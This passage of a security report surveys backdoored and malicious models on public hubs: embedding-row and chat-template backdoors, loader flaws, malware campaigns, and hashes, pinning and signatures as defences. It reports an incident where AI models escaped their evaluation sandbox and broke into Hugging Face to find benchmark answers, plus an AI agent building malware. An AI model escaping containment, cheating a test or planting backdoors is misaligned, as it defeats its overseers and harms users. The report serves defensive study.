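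*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. An attitude is harder to memorise than a fixed string, so the result may reflect this type of trigger more than the method in general.

Other methods search for the trigger by optimisation. For a classifier f and a suspected target label y, the tester looks for a short insertion t that gives most texts that label:

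t* = arg min Σₓ L(f(x⊕t), y).

If a very short candidate trigger t works on nearly every text, the model probably has a backdoor. Searching for such a trigger, called trigger inversion, was one of two main strategies in TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. TrojAI began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended it to cover removing backdoors as well as finding them.

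Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, conclude that inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew, though it needs a lot of computation. The other strategy, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, is much faster and did best on small models when the tester had reference models. In large models, a backdoor changes the overall statistics too little to notice.

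Inversion can also find triggers that nobody planted. An image model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize cows, and an attacker can exploit that reliance as they would a planted backdoor. Such a trigger is a real weakness, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for large language models because there are too many possible inputs, the trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and the tester has no short list of labels from which to choose y. They also consider removing a backdoor without harming the model an unsolved problem, and part of the backdoor may remain after a repair.

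A tester can sometimes detect a backdoor without the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also activated backdoored language models, so a search has several chances to succeed. This doesn't help testers find an altered embedding row, which has an effect only when its own token appears in the input.

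### Tests on a single altered embedding row

None of these methods appears to have a published detection rate for generative models in which the attacker changed only one embedding row. Tanveer's experiments come closest. Comparing the edited Phi-2 with the original revealed the edit, which probably changed one embedding row but also changed the output matrix.

Tanveer's scanner detected an edited embedding matrix in a Llama model without having the original for comparison. When the scanner inserted reserved token 247, which is otherwise unused, the model produced a request to open the Windows calculator. The edit may have covered more than one row, and Llama 3.2 models also use the embedding matrix for output. The scanner gave the weaker label "suspicious" to only one altered model, a related version packaged for Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers.

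Bulut's script would not produce a page for such a model. It is written for fine-tuning that leaves the embedding matrix unchanged, and it stops if the matrix differs from the original. The matrix contains 168 million of Gemma 3 270M's 268 million weights, so the page covers only the other 100 million. The stop is still a useful warning if the supplier says that the embeddings were frozen, and subtracting the original matrix from the supplied one would then identify the changed row.

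Sampling text from the model is unlikely to reveal its trigger. If the input and output embedding matrices are separate, an altered input row has no effect on the sampled text until the model generates the trigger. A token with a frequency of one in a million has a 1.5% chance of appearing in 512 samples of 30 tokens each.

Trying every token, as testers can with a classifier, is more promising. Phi-2's embedding matrix has 51,200 rows, so testing each row with ten prompts would take 512,000 short generations. A working trigger should push the ten answers towards the same text, which a program can detect without knowing the target. Ordinary special tokens may also make the answers alike, for instance by ending each one immediately, so a person would still have to review the results. The scan would also miss a trigger that works only in a particular kind of conversation.

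## Harmful files found on public model hubs, 2023 to 2026

The attacks described so far were experiments, except for PoisonGPT, which was a company's demonstration in 2023. Criminals also use model hubs, mostly to spread ordinary malware. A harmful repository can contain code that runs when someone loads the model, an altered text file such as a chat template, or altered weights. Most reported incidents involve code, and a few recent ones involve text files.

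### Code that runs on loading

A pickle file can run commands as soon as someone opens it, and a repository can also include Python programs for the loading software to run. In an early scan of Hugging Face, the security company JFrog flagged about 100 models, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. About half could hijack objects on the user's device, and about a fifth opened a reverse shell, which lets an outsider type commands on the machine. JFrog said other security researchers may have uploaded some of them.

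Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of malicious files on model hubs in *Models Are Codes*. They built a tool called MalHug and ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. They found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700, and nine malicious scripts among 176,000 datasets. Some of the files opened reverse shells, while others stole browser passwords or collected information about the machine.

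Hugging Face already scanned pickle files with an antivirus program and listed the functions each file imports. Zhao and colleagues argue that such a list is a poor guide because it doesn't show what the code does with those functions. Their tool, MalHug, extracts the code without running it, looks for risky functions, and then traces how data moves through the program. This can show, for example, that the code reads a password on one line and sends it to another machine on a later line.

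Attackers also need people to trust the repository. Zhao and colleagues describe how attackers can exploit someone else's reputation by using a leaked access token to get into a respected account or by registering a name that a well-known organisation has abandoned.

Popularity figures can also be faked. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer examined a repository that imitated OpenAI and distributed password-stealing malware. The repository showed 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. Claw Times reports that most of the accounts behind the likes appeared to be automatically generated and that the download count may have been inflated too.

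Other cases were much smaller. *Hugging Face*, a German news report from heise online, describes models from early 2025 that used pickle to open a reverse shell. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository from March 2026 that contained only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file and no real weights. The repository was downloaded 108 times in three days. When the researchers found it, every scanner on the site had either reported no issue or not yet finished.

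### Flaws in the loading software

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading language models, has a setting called trust_remote_code. When it is False, the library should refuse to run Python code from a model's repository. In June 2026 the company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-4372, that bypassed this protection.

Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, explains that the library copied entries from a model's configuration file straight into its internal settings, including private settings that outsiders were never meant to control. One of these selects a kernel, a small program that speeds up part of the calculation on a graphics card. A harmful configuration file could name a kernel in the attacker's repository, and the library would download and run it without warning the user.

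The attack worked only if the user had installed an optional package for kernels, which is common on servers with graphics cards. According to Tarre (2026), in *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. People and automated systems had downloaded the vulnerable versions about 232 million times before the fix. Far fewer machines must have been exposed, since many downloads were repeats and many users did not have the package. The exploits Underhill describes were demonstrations.

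Diffusers, a related library used mainly for image-generating models, had similar problems. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three publicly listed flaws, all caused by the library checking for custom code at one point and loading it at another. In one case, the loader looked for a file that the check ignored. In another, an attacker could change the configuration file in the roughly 0.3 seconds between two requests. The owner of a popular repository could make the change briefly, so that a few users downloaded the harmful version, and then reverse it.

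Zafran Security found these flaws, and Hugging Face fixed them in Diffusers 0.38.0 on 1 May 2026. Zafran published the details nearly three months later. It also reported a similar flaw in Transformers. Safe weight files would not have protected users from these attacks, because the harmful code was in other files.

### Fake models from autumn 2026

In October 2026, Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories, uploaded from seven accounts, that posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) gives a total of more than 32,000 downloads. The attackers targeted servers with graphics cards. They didn't need a software flaw, because their code ran when the owner had turned off the protection by setting trust_remote_code to True.

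One repository, qwen2-tiny, accounted for 28,412 of the downloads but contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a system process and removed any rival miners it found. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face's scanners checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and missed what the Python script did. The company removed the first group of accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

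Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. Tens of thousands of powerful servers mining for weeks would have earned much more, so the number of infected machines was probably much lower than the number of downloads.

On 24 November 2026, JFrog found a campaign that an AI agent appeared to be running. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model whose configuration file directed the loading software to the attacker's Python code. The code collected passwords and access keys from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository.

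Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, and the code stole and published the agent's keys and task list. JFrog concluded from these that the agent was ARTEX, a hacking system running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it. Five hours later, the same account published a second model, which contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had stolen data from anyone else.

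A user who measured the accuracy of one of these fakes, or compared its weights with a reference copy, would soon notice that it wasn't the advertised model, but the code might already have run by then.

### Altered chat templates

A chat template is a small program that runs before every reply to prepare the model's input. Someone who edits it can add instructions that the user never sees.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, first posted in February, tested this on 18 models. Let m be a conversation and T(m) the text that the original template produces from it. The attacker chooses a trigger phrase τ and a hidden instruction π, and replaces T with

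T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ; T(m) otherwise.

Accuracy tests miss an altered embedding row for the same reason. Without the trigger, the model receives the same input as before, so benchmark scores don't change. The weights are also unchanged, so comparing them would find nothing.

The trigger reduced the models' accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average. When the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker, the models did so more than 80% of the time. In tests covering 3,868 episodes, the attack also made agents misuse their tools, and the defences supplied with those tests did not stop it. Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned files to Hugging Face, and the files passed every automated scan.

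The attack works because models are good at following instructions. It requires much less skill than poisoning weights, since the attacker adds fewer than ten lines to the template and doesn't train anything.

But a person can read a template, unlike an embedding row. Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, containing only 3,130 distinct templates. One reviewer spending ten minutes on each template could read them all in about 520 hours, or 13 working weeks, and would then only need to read new ones.

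### The Malspark scan

Real attackers were using chat templates by November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the security project Malspark. The scan found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total.

Two of the harmful files were GGUF models uploaded by an account called Mir2k. Each had a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that software for running GGUF models does not read. The program, called ollie, could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. The models' templates were harmless when uploaded, but on 26 November the account replaced both with versions that made the models begin every answer with a command for the user to run. Pasting that command into Windows PowerShell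 would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out that loading the file did nothing by itself. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues had classed GGUF as safe because it can't run code when loaded. That is still true, but the Mir2k attack relied on the user to run the code.

The other three models were identical copies from an account called timdedid. When a user's message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction telling an agent to download and run a script. This trigger is far more common than the rare strings used in embedding poisoning. A frequent trigger would ruin a classifier's accuracy, but an attack on an agent with command-line access works if the agent follows the instruction once. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

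Hugging Face disabled all five repositories. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported a final count of 2,807 downloads and found a copy of one timdedid model still available from Ollama's library on 28 November. As with the fake Qwen2 models, this is the number of downloads, not infected computers.

Five models in 3.27 million is a very low rate, but most of those repositories probably had nothing for the scan to examine. The scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories and read 572,184 chat templates. The result also depended on when the scan was run. On 25 November, the Mir2k templates would have passed, and only the programs attached to the files would have revealed that the models were harmful.

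### Remapping the vocabulary

An attacker could also edit only the vocabulary file, so that a word points to a different row of the embedding matrix. Suppose "cf" points to row 100 and a rare word of praise points to row 200. If the attacker swaps the two entries, the model processes "cf" as praise, although every weight still matches the official file. Accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changes because both words are rare.

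The attacker can only choose among existing rows. Yang and colleagues computed a new row to outweigh the rest of the text, and an existing row would usually have a much weaker effect. Even Kurita and colleagues' embedding surgery, without poison training, succeeded only 38.6% of the time.

In a generative model, the vocabulary also turns the model's output numbers back into text, so swapping two entries could make the user see one word where the model had output the other. Users can detect any such change by comparing the vocabulary file with the original, but checking only the weights would miss it.

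### The July 2026 intrusion

An intruder inside the hub could do more harm than someone with an ordinary account, because any file the intruder altered would appear under the real publisher's name. Hugging Face had an intrusion of this kind in July 2026, and OpenAI (2026) later announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype.

OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with their usual refusals reduced. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in software that fetched packages and used it to get out. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's solutions.

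The agents entered Hugging Face through the system that processes datasets. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's 27 July report, counts about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including the escape from OpenAI's test environment. The agents took control of several internal computer clusters and gained write access to some of the company's source code.

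Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications that users host on the platform. The later report reached the same conclusion. It also found that the source code had no unauthorised changes and that the company's published software packages matched their expected checksums.

These are the company's own findings. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that the absence of an unauthorised release doesn't show that the agents lacked the access to make one. The agents were also looking for test answers and had no obvious reason to alter anyone's weights. The outcome is therefore a poor guide to what an intruder who wanted to poison a popular model could have achieved.

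### Altered weights

In none of these incidents did investigators report weights that someone had altered to plant a behaviour.

The lack of such reports is weak evidence that weight tampering is rare. Suppose a scan covers N repositories, a share r of them have poisoned weights, and the scan flags a poisoned model with probability s. The expected number of discoveries is

N × r × s.

MalHug looks for harmful code, and the Malspark scan looked for suspicious templates and data appended to files. Neither tests what a model has learned, so s is practically zero for an altered embedding row. Düzgün would have reported the same five malicious models even if 3,000 of the 3.27 million repositories had contained such a row.

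Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, can also rebuild a GGUF file without the hidden program. It leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain.

Poisoned weights are also harder to confirm than malicious code. An analyst can read a password-stealing script and say what it does, but with a strange embedding row they still have to show that some input makes it harmful and that the change wasn't a side effect of honest fine-tuning. Victims are less likely to complain, too, because a spam filter that lets through a few extra messages looks like any other imperfect filter, whereas a cryptocurrency miner slows down the server.

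### Which danger is more pressing

The reasons to put executable code first are what attackers have done and what they stand to gain. Harmful code works on the first machine that loads it and can steal every password stored there, even if the attacker doesn't know what the victim wanted the model for. Attackers can write it without knowing any machine learning, and a fake repository doesn't even need to contain a model.

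An attacker who alters an embedding row has to wait longer for a result. A developer has to choose the file, the backdoor has to survive fine-tuning, and the attacker then has to get the trigger into the finished product's input. Even then, the attack may produce only one wrong label. If the trigger is a company name, customers will type it themselves, but most planted triggers would be useful only against a known target.

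Harmful code can also steal a publisher's access token, which lets an attacker replace the weights in the publisher's repository. Protecting machines from such code therefore removes one of the easier ways to poison a popular model.

Weight tampering may be under-counted because the hubs' scanners can miss it. Fogel and colleagues compare attack methods and list as advantages of poisoning a model during training that it evades the hubs' scans and that the backdoor persists each time the user reloads the model. The disadvantages they list are that it costs more and requires access to training. Changing one row of a finished classifier's weights avoids much of that cost, because the attacker only has to download the model and edit 768 numbers.

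Attackers may also start tampering with weights as other methods stop working. Pillar Security, where Fogel works, demonstrated hidden instructions in chat templates in July 2025, and criminals were using the technique 16 months later. All five models Düzgün found were advertised as "uncensored". Users of such models already expect the weights to differ from the official ones, so a further change would not surprise them.

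However, Kurita and colleagues published their weight-poisoning method in 2020, so attackers have had years to adopt it. They may have had little reason to, because a short script in a fake repository still works.

For developers who load models from unknown accounts, harmful code is a more urgent problem than tampered weights, because there is direct evidence of it and it does immediate damage. How often people tamper with weights is still unknown, and better code scans will not answer that question.

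Testing a sample of models for learned behaviour would help. Scanning a random sample of 3,000 BERT classifiers for single-token triggers would take one machine about 106 days, at 51 minutes per classifier. If none had a working single-token trigger, the true rate among such classifiers would be below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The scan would miss two-word triggers, and generative models would need a separate test that takes more compute.

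## What hashes, safe file formats and signatures can establish

Hashes and signatures help users check that a model file is the one its publisher released, and safe file formats help ensure that loading it won't run a program. These safeguards are easier to use than testing every downloaded model for hidden behaviour, which few users can do, but none of them involves examining what the weights do.

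### Hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value. SHA-256, the common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The user accepts a file only if its hash matches the value they expect.

Changing a single number in one row of BERT's embedding matrix gives the 440-megabyte file an unrelated hash. An attacker would need about 2^256 (10^77) attempts to produce an altered file with the original hash, so for practical purposes a match establishes that two files are identical. To check a file, the user needs only the original's 64-character hash, not a full reference copy. A mismatch doesn't show which row changed or whether the change did any harm.

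Harmless differences between files also change the hash. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that the program that makes GGUF files can write a local file path into its output. Two people can therefore produce files with identical weights but different hashes. Liu and Tsai avoided this problem by hashing each array of weights separately.

The check also depends on where h comes from. An attacker who supplies an altered file F′ can supply h′ = H(F′) with it, and the two will match. Tanveer makes the same point about checksums that arrive with a malicious model. The user has to get h through a channel the attacker doesn't control, such as a colleague's record of an earlier download. Gensim's checksums do not meet this condition.

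### Safetensors and the conversion service

Hugging Face developed safetensors in 2022 and made it the default format in 2023. Loading a safetensors file can't run hidden code, but the file can still contain an altered embedding row.

Many older models existed only as pickle files, so Hugging Face offered a service to convert them. In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could hijack it. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes how the service worked:

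1. A visitor entered the name of any public repository, without having to prove that they owned it.
2. The service opened the repository's pickle file to read the weights, which also ran any commands hidden in the file.
3. It saved the weights as safetensors and checked that the sizes of the two files differed by no more than 1%.
4. An official account, SFconvertbot, sent the new file to the repository's owner as a proposed change.

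The researchers submitted a pickle file to the live service, where its hidden commands disabled the size check and contacted an outside server. Judging by the service's code, the same commands could have stolen the official account's access token, though the researchers did not take it. With the token, an attacker could have proposed changes to any repository on the site in the name of Hugging Face's bot. In a separate test application, the researchers' changes to a running program remained after they reloaded the page, so an attacker could have tampered with every model that later visitors converted.

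The size check would not have caught an altered embedding row anyway, because replacing 768 numbers with 768 others leaves the file the same size. The owner would have received a valid safetensors file containing a backdoor.

By then the bot had made 42,657 contributions, and organisations including Google and Microsoft had accepted some. HiddenLayer found no compromised model and told Hugging Face about the flaw before publishing. It advised owners to check their converted weights, which they could do by comparing them with the originals.

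It is unclear how widely people use the format. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 6.6% of the models released with weights use it, which is so low for a default format that the study may have missed some models that do.

### Fixed versions

A developer can keep a program from picking up later changes to a repository by pinning the download to a commit, a saved state of the repository identified by a 40-character hash of its files and history. For a large weight file, the repository holds a small record containing the file's SHA-256 hash, so changing the weights produces a new commit.

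Anyone who controls the account can point a branch name such as "main" or a version tag such as "v1.0.0" to another commit, so neither fixes the version. If the program loads the weights and the tokenizer separately, each needs its own pin. Otherwise a developer could keep the original weights but receive an altered vocabulary file.

Few developers seem to do this. Hinds and Kammel, in *Silent Injection*, searched GitHub's 50,000 most popular open-source repositories and found 1,668 that used Hugging Face's Transformers library. They classed 1,618 (97%, although their headline figure is 99%) as unsafe, 48 as partly safe and 2 as safe.

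"Unsafe" here means that a source-code scanner found downloads without a fixed commit, not that anyone tampered with a model. The count may include some harmless code, because developers use the same loading function for models stored on their own machines, which have no commit to specify. Hinds and Kammel do not explain how they treated such cases. Even if they misclassified several hundred repositories, most of the sample would still lack a fixed version.

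A developer who pins a version that already has a backdoor will keep getting the backdoor. A pin is also only a request to the hub, so anyone worried about an intruder there should recompute the hashes of the downloaded files.

### Reused names

A repository's name can also pass to a different owner. Hugging Face models have names of the form author/model, and when an author deletes their account, somebody else can register the author name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two ways to exploit this.

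In the simpler case, the author deletes the account and its models. Programs that use them stop working until an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model under it. In the other case, the author transfers the models to a new account before deleting the old one, for instance after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update their code. If an attacker then registers the old name, the redirection ends and the same programs download the attacker's model.

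Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both catalogues still listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one abandoned name for each service, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, and gained access to the machine that ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could register. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began daily scans for models whose authors had disappeared. When they published their report that September, they said the underlying risk remained.

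Pinning protects against this attack. The attacker's repository won't contain the pinned commit, so the download fails. If the attacker copies the original history to make the commit available, the user gets the original files. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend keeping a scanned copy of the model in the organisation's own storage.

### Signatures

A signature links a hash to whoever signed it. The signer uses a private key to sign the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An attacker who replaces the file can compute a new hash but can't sign it without the signer's private key.

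Hugging Face lets users sign their commits, but hardly anyone did in 2023, the latest year with a count. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined 2.02 million commits from that year and found signatures on about 1,240, or one in 1,600. Only 296 of those were valid. The researchers could not determine why the others failed, because Hugging Face does not publish its users' public keys. On Maven Central, which hosts Java software and requires signatures, 97.1% of files were signed.

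The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software for model publishers in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer first makes a manifest, a list of the model's files with a hash for each. The signature covers the whole manifest and is stored in a separate file, so signing leaves the model unchanged.

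The signer can use an ordinary key or Sigstore, a service that saves publishers from having to look after a long-lived one. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the process works like this:

1. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as a company's login system.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a key for a short time, long enough to sign one model.
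3. The publisher signs the model, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log.
4. The user downloads the model and its signature, and gives the verification program the identity they expect.
5. The program recomputes the hashes and checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry.

The public log lets a company look for signatures made in its name without permission. Checking the signer's identity matters just as much, because an impostor can produce a valid signature under their own name. IBM tells users of its signed Granite models to check that the signature lists the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login system. IBM describes the signing feature as experimental.

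A signature cannot reveal alterations made before signing, and publishers sign at different stages. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, recommend signing during training and checking the signature every time someone uses the model. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has, since March 2025, signed every model in its NGC catalogue just before publishing it. Its example is Meta's Llama 3.1, which users verify with NVIDIA's certificate. This confirms that they have the file NVIDIA published, but they must still trust NVIDIA to have started from the right one.

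Kaggle, a model hub owned by Google, tried signing models automatically at upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) explains that the signature uses the uploader's identity on the hub. The signature shows which account uploaded a file, but the account's name may be misleading. If Mithril Security had uploaded PoisonGPT to such a hub as "EleuterAI", a misspelling of "EleutherAI", the model would have received a valid signature under the misspelled name.

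*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out templates and settings, which an attacker can then change. Signing the complete release prevents this if the user verifies all of it before running the model.

### Converted models

A publisher's signature on the full-precision weights doesn't apply to a rounded GGUF version. Whoever converts the weights can sign the GGUF file, but that signature shows only who made the file, and a dishonest converter could alter an embedding row before signing.

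To connect a GGUF file to the original weights, someone has to repeat the conversion and check whether the hashes match. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found none that recorded enough information to do this. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, but none recorded how the conversion software had been compiled.

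This detail affects the weights because processors round numbers differently. To calculate a × b + c, some round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others combine the two operations and round once. The tiny difference can change the scale the conversion program uses for a block of weights, and therefore the numbers it stores. In tests on two kinds of computer, default settings produced different files for three of four GGUF types. Turning off the combined operation made the files match for all four types, and the effect on the model's predictions was too small to distinguish from zero.

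Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight published files from four repositories. They reproduced one using only the information on the model cards, and seven after working out the missing compiler setting and the exact rounding format of each array.

A user who can't rebuild a file exactly might accept small differences and look for suspiciously large ones. Liu and Tsai showed that this approach can miss a change to a single embedding row. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has one matrix for both input and output, so raising a token's output score takes only small changes to its row. They moved numbers in the row by one rounding step each, and never by more than a tenth of the matrix's standard deviation. The edited model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" but passed all three of their statistical checks.

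The method worked on two of three prompts, and the model's answer to "two plus two equals" did not change. The edit needed no trigger word, unlike the attack that Yang and colleagues described. Still, it shows that a tolerance for legitimate rounding differences can let a harmful edit through. An exact rebuild would expose any such edit, because changing even one number gives a different hash. But if the full-precision weights already contain a backdoor, the rebuild will reproduce it.

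### Bills of materials and official guidance

A bill of materials lists a product's components. For a model, it might name the base model, datasets and software that the supplier used. CycloneDX ML-BOM is one format for this. If a base model turns out to have a backdoor, a company with good lists can quickly find which of its products use that model.

The supplier writes the list. Users can compare a listed hash with a file, and a signature shows who wrote the list, but users usually can't confirm that the supplier used the named dataset and no other. Liu and Tsai found that none of the signing and provenance specifications they examined requires the supplier to identify the exact calibration data used in a conversion. One draft standard for recording a model's history does include hashes of the original weights, the converted file and the conversion tool. It also sets error limits for each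 layer, but a small targeted edit could stay within them.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to address certain attacks where appropriate, including the manipulation of pretrained components. It does not prescribe signatures or bills of materials, and a film-review classifier would not normally count as high-risk. In voluntary guidance from April 2024, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies advised organisations to use checksums and digital signatures to confirm the origin and integrity of AI files. Industry advice includes a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) for producers and users of signed models.

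### A fine-tuned BERT from an unknown account

Suppose an unknown account publishes a version of BERT fine-tuned on film reviews, with the weights in safetensors format and the complete release signed by the publisher. In the first scenario, the release is clean, but a month later an intruder takes over the account and replaces the embedding row for the token "cf". In the second, the publisher replaces that row before signing.

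| Safeguard | Intruder alters the row after publication | Publisher alters the row before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Hash shown beside the file | Misses it if the intruder updates the hash | Misses it |
| Hash the user obtained before the intrusion | Catches it | Misses it |
| Safetensors | Misses it | Misses it |
| Pin to the original commit | Keeps the user on the honest version | Keeps the user on the altered version |
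| Publisher's signature, with a key the intruder lacks | Catches it | Misses it |
| Automatic signature from the hub at upload | Misses it if the intruder uploads from the publisher's account | Misses it |
| Bill of materials | Catches it only if it includes a trusted hash of the weights | Misses it |

In the first scenario, someone who discovers the model after the intrusion and pins the current commit has pinned the altered version. The publisher's signature still protects this user, as long as they know whose signature to expect and reject a model without it. Otherwise the intruder could delete the signature or sign the altered model under another name.

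In the second scenario, the weights are altered before the publisher hashes, signs and uploads them. Every user receives the altered weights, so the hash matches and the signature is valid. Users have no honest hash for comparison because the publisher never released the unaltered weights. The hash of Google's original BERT doesn't help either, because honest fine-tuning would also have changed it. To find the altered row, the user has to examine the weights or test the model with the trigger.

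The signature may still be useful after someone finds the backdoor. Unless someone had stolen the key, it is evidence that the altered embedding row was already there when the publisher signed, so the publisher can't easily blame a later intruder. But if the publisher is an unknown account, the name on the certificate may be only a disposable email address.
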